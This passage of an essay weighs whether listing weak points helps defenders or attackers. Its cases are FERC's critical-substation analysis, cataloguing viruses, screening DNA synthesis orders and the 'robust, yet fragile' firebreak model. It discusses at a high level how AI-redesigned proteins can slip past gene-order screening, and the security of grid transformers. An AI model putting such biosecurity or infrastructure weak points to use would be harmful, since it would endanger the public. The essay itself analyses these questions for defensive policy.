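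This doesn't entirely discredit the analysis. FERC's staff had presented the scenarios to industry and federal officials as potentially devastating, and called them "hypothetical" only when asking the Energy Department whether the material was classified. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts accept that severe regional blackouts are technically possible. The service also cites a 1990 study by Congress's technology office, which found that destroying more than three substations would cause long blackouts in many areas.

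Part of the difficulty is that the danger comes from combinations of weak points, as it did with the two OpenBSD bugs. Operators usually plan for the loss of one substation and can send power another way. But a list of 30 substations contains over 14 million possible sets of nine, and the effect of losing each set depends on the weather, the demand and which lines are already out of service, so the list alone doesn't show which sets are dangerous.

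### Who may see the list

The chairman wanted to show the results to power companies so that they would improve security. His staff feared that terrorists could use the results, and had people sign nondisclosure agreements before seeing them. In February 2014, within a year of the first briefing, the national press reported on the analysis.

Officials were reluctant to classify the information because many people at the power companies would then have needed security clearances before they could fix anything. The inspector general replied that the government already had ways to share secrets with industry. He also found that officials apparently had no way to punish people outside the government, including former employees, for disclosing sensitive material that wasn't classified.

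The chairman argued that the analysis drew only on public sources. If so, attackers could have repeated it, and in 2014 a security company did publish a summary of its own list of 14 critical substations. Nobody seems to have reported how many of the 14 were among FERC's 30. A large overlap would mean that secrecy protected very little. If the overlap was small, attackers would learn something new from a leak of either list, though a small overlap might also mean that neither list was very good.

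In April 2013, gunmen disabled transformers at a large substation in Metcalf, California. FERC ordered new rules in March 2014 and approved the first version that November in *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014). The rules require certain owners to identify their own critical sites, assess the threats to them and carry out security plans. Because the list of critical sites is spread among many companies, one leak reveals less. But an owner may overlook a substation whose loss would be dangerous only if another company's substation also failed.

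Changing the rules is slow. FERC approved the latest version on September 10, 2026, and owners have until October 1, 2028, to comply, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*. A browser with weekly updates will release about 100 versions in that time. The standards body's draft, NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), allowed owners 24 months to determine whether the rules apply to them, write their methods, make the assessments and hire outside reviewers.

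Even a disputed list of substations can save money by narrowing down which transformers need spares. A large transformer costs up to $7.5 million before transport and installation, so a spare for each of the 2,100 largest would cost up to about $16 billion. If the 30 substations have four large transformers each, spares for those alone would cost at most $900 million. Owners would also have to move the spares. One transformer described in the Congressional Research Service's report weighs 435 tons, and the country had fewer than 20 railcars that could carry 500 tons or more.

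### Cataloguing viruses

Some biologists have wanted to do for viruses what DHS tried to do for infrastructure. In *The Global Virome Project*, Carroll, Daszak and colleagues (2018) estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from families that can infect people. They thought finding all of them would cost about $7 billion, but finding 71% would cost $1.2 billion. That is about $1,000 per virus for the first 71% and $12,000 per virus for the rest, so this search also gets more expensive as it goes on.

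The total number of virus species in mammals is very uncertain. In *Global estimates of mammalian viral diversity accounting for host sharing*, Colin Carlson and colleagues (2019) estimated that there are only about 40,000. Higher estimates had assumed that the number of viruses grows in proportion to the number of host species. Ten host species with ten viruses each would carry 100 different viruses if they shared none, but as few as ten if they shared them all.

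Even a complete catalogue of viruses would not show which one will cause the next pandemic. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argued in *Pandemics* that very few of them ever would, and that money would be better spent on watching for new infections in people. Defenders also have no equivalent of a patch, since they can't remove a virus from the world's bats. They could develop vaccines, but not for thousands of viruses that may never infect anyone. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would be more useful because it could protect against undiscovered ones, much as a memory-safe programming language prevents memory errors that nobody has found.

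The catalogue could also help attackers. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned that publicly identifying a virus as capable of causing a pandemic would give it to everyone with the skill to make viruses. This objection is much stronger against testing which viruses are dangerous than against collecting them, because an attacker would learn little from a list of a million mostly harmless viruses. The US government launched a $125 million virus-hunting program called DEEP VZN in 2021 and ended it in 2023, after critics raised concerns about its safety.

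### Checking orders for genes

Defenders may do better at a point that many attackers would have to pass. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous genes and proteins. Bostrom suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

Such a check can fail if AI redesigns a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that existing screening software could not reliably detect such designs. The software's makers then updated it, and the new versions caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to still work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which designs would work, so the detection rate for proteins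 that actually work could be higher or lower.

They told the people who could fix the problem, waited for the updates before publishing, and restricted access to the sensitive details, much as careful researchers do with a software flaw. The updates work only at companies that install them, and a company that doesn't screen orders at all is like an unpatched server. The remaining 3% also matters, since one missed order could be enough to cause serious harm.

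### Robust, yet fragile

Closing the weak points on a list can make a system worse at handling problems that aren't on it. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle gave a theory of this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). They describe systems that people or evolution have tuned to cope with expected shocks as "robust, yet fragile", because the tuning can leave them extremely sensitive to unexpected ones.

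One of their models is a forest with firebreaks. In a simplified version, a manager divides ten firebreaks between an eastern and a western half, and the area a fire burns is 1,000 hectares divided by the number of firebreaks in its half. Lightning starts 16 fires in the east for every one in the west. With five firebreaks in each half, every fire burns 200 hectares. The best division is eight in the east and two in the west, which lowers the average to 147 hectares but means that a fire in the west burns 500. If the lightning pattern reverses, with 16 fires in the west for every one in the east, the average rises to 478 hectares. An arsonist who knows the plan can burn 500 hectares every time by starting fires in the west.

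Power transformers are one example. The Congressional Research Service notes that manufacturers build them to withstand lightning, hurricanes and surges in the network, but that people can easily damage them on purpose. Unlike weather, attackers look for whatever the designers thought unlikely.

In the firebreak example, protecting one place takes resources from another. A defense can also create a new danger directly. During the Cold War, a superpower could protect its missiles from a surprise attack by building many hardened silos. But Bostrom points out that a large arsenal could have let it destroy the other side's missiles first, which would have made war more likely in a crisis. In software, attackers often get in through the security devices that companies install to protect their networks. Most patches don't create new dangers. For example, adding a missing check to OpenBSD doesn't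 weaken any other program, unless the patch itself contains a mistake.

Attackers may also move to the next target. Suppose an analyst ranks substations by the damage their loss would do, and guards make the top 30 safe. If each loss would do 1% less damage than the one ranked above it, the best remaining target is still 74% as damaging as the first. If each would do 20% less, the best remaining target is 0.1% as damaging. Schneier asked whether flaws are sparse or dense, and grid defenders need to know the same about critical sites.

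A reader in the LessWrong discussion goes further with a "Fragile World Hypothesis", in which a certain type of complexity is itself a source of risk. If that is right, no list of sites or inventions could contain every danger, because some dangers would come from how the parts work together.

### How long a list stays dangerous

| | Can people list the weak points? | Can they close them? | How fast? | Does the list help attackers? |
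|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Increasingly, for known kinds of flaw | Yes, if somebody maintains the program | Days to months, but years for some users | Yes, until users install the fix |
| Electricity grid | Roughly, though experts dispute which combinations matter | Partly, with guards, barriers and spare parts | Years | Yes, for as long as the sites stay critical and exposed |
| Animal viruses | Partly, and estimates of the total differ about fortyfold | No, but vaccines and monitoring can protect people | Months to years for each vaccine | Yes, if it identifies the dangerous ones |
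| Gene orders | Known threats, and most predicted variants of them | Partly, at companies that screen | As fast as companies update their software | Yes, especially if it shows what screening misses |
| Future inventions | No | Not by recalling them, though later inventions may protect people | Unknown | Yes, because describing a danger may reveal it |

The last two columns are connected. A list of software flaws loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fixes, whereas a list of substations can stay useful to them for decades. Suppose any secret list has a 5% chance of leaking each year. The chance that it leaks before defenders have closed everything on it is about 0.4% if they need a month and 40% if they need ten years. So defenders who can fix weak points quickly should search as widely as they can, while those who can't should perhaps list only as many as they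 are ready to fix.

Some defenses work without anyone first listing the weak points. A spare transformer that fits many substations is useful whichever one fails, whether from an attack, a storm or a mistake. Most large transformers are custom-made, and in 2010 a new one usually took 5 to 16 months to arrive. DHS therefore paid for a lighter, more adaptable model that was meant to restore power within days and could stand in for about a quarter of the 2,100 largest transformers. Engineers installed three in Texas during a 2012 drill. Those three kept working in regular service, but no power company had ordered one by May 2015.
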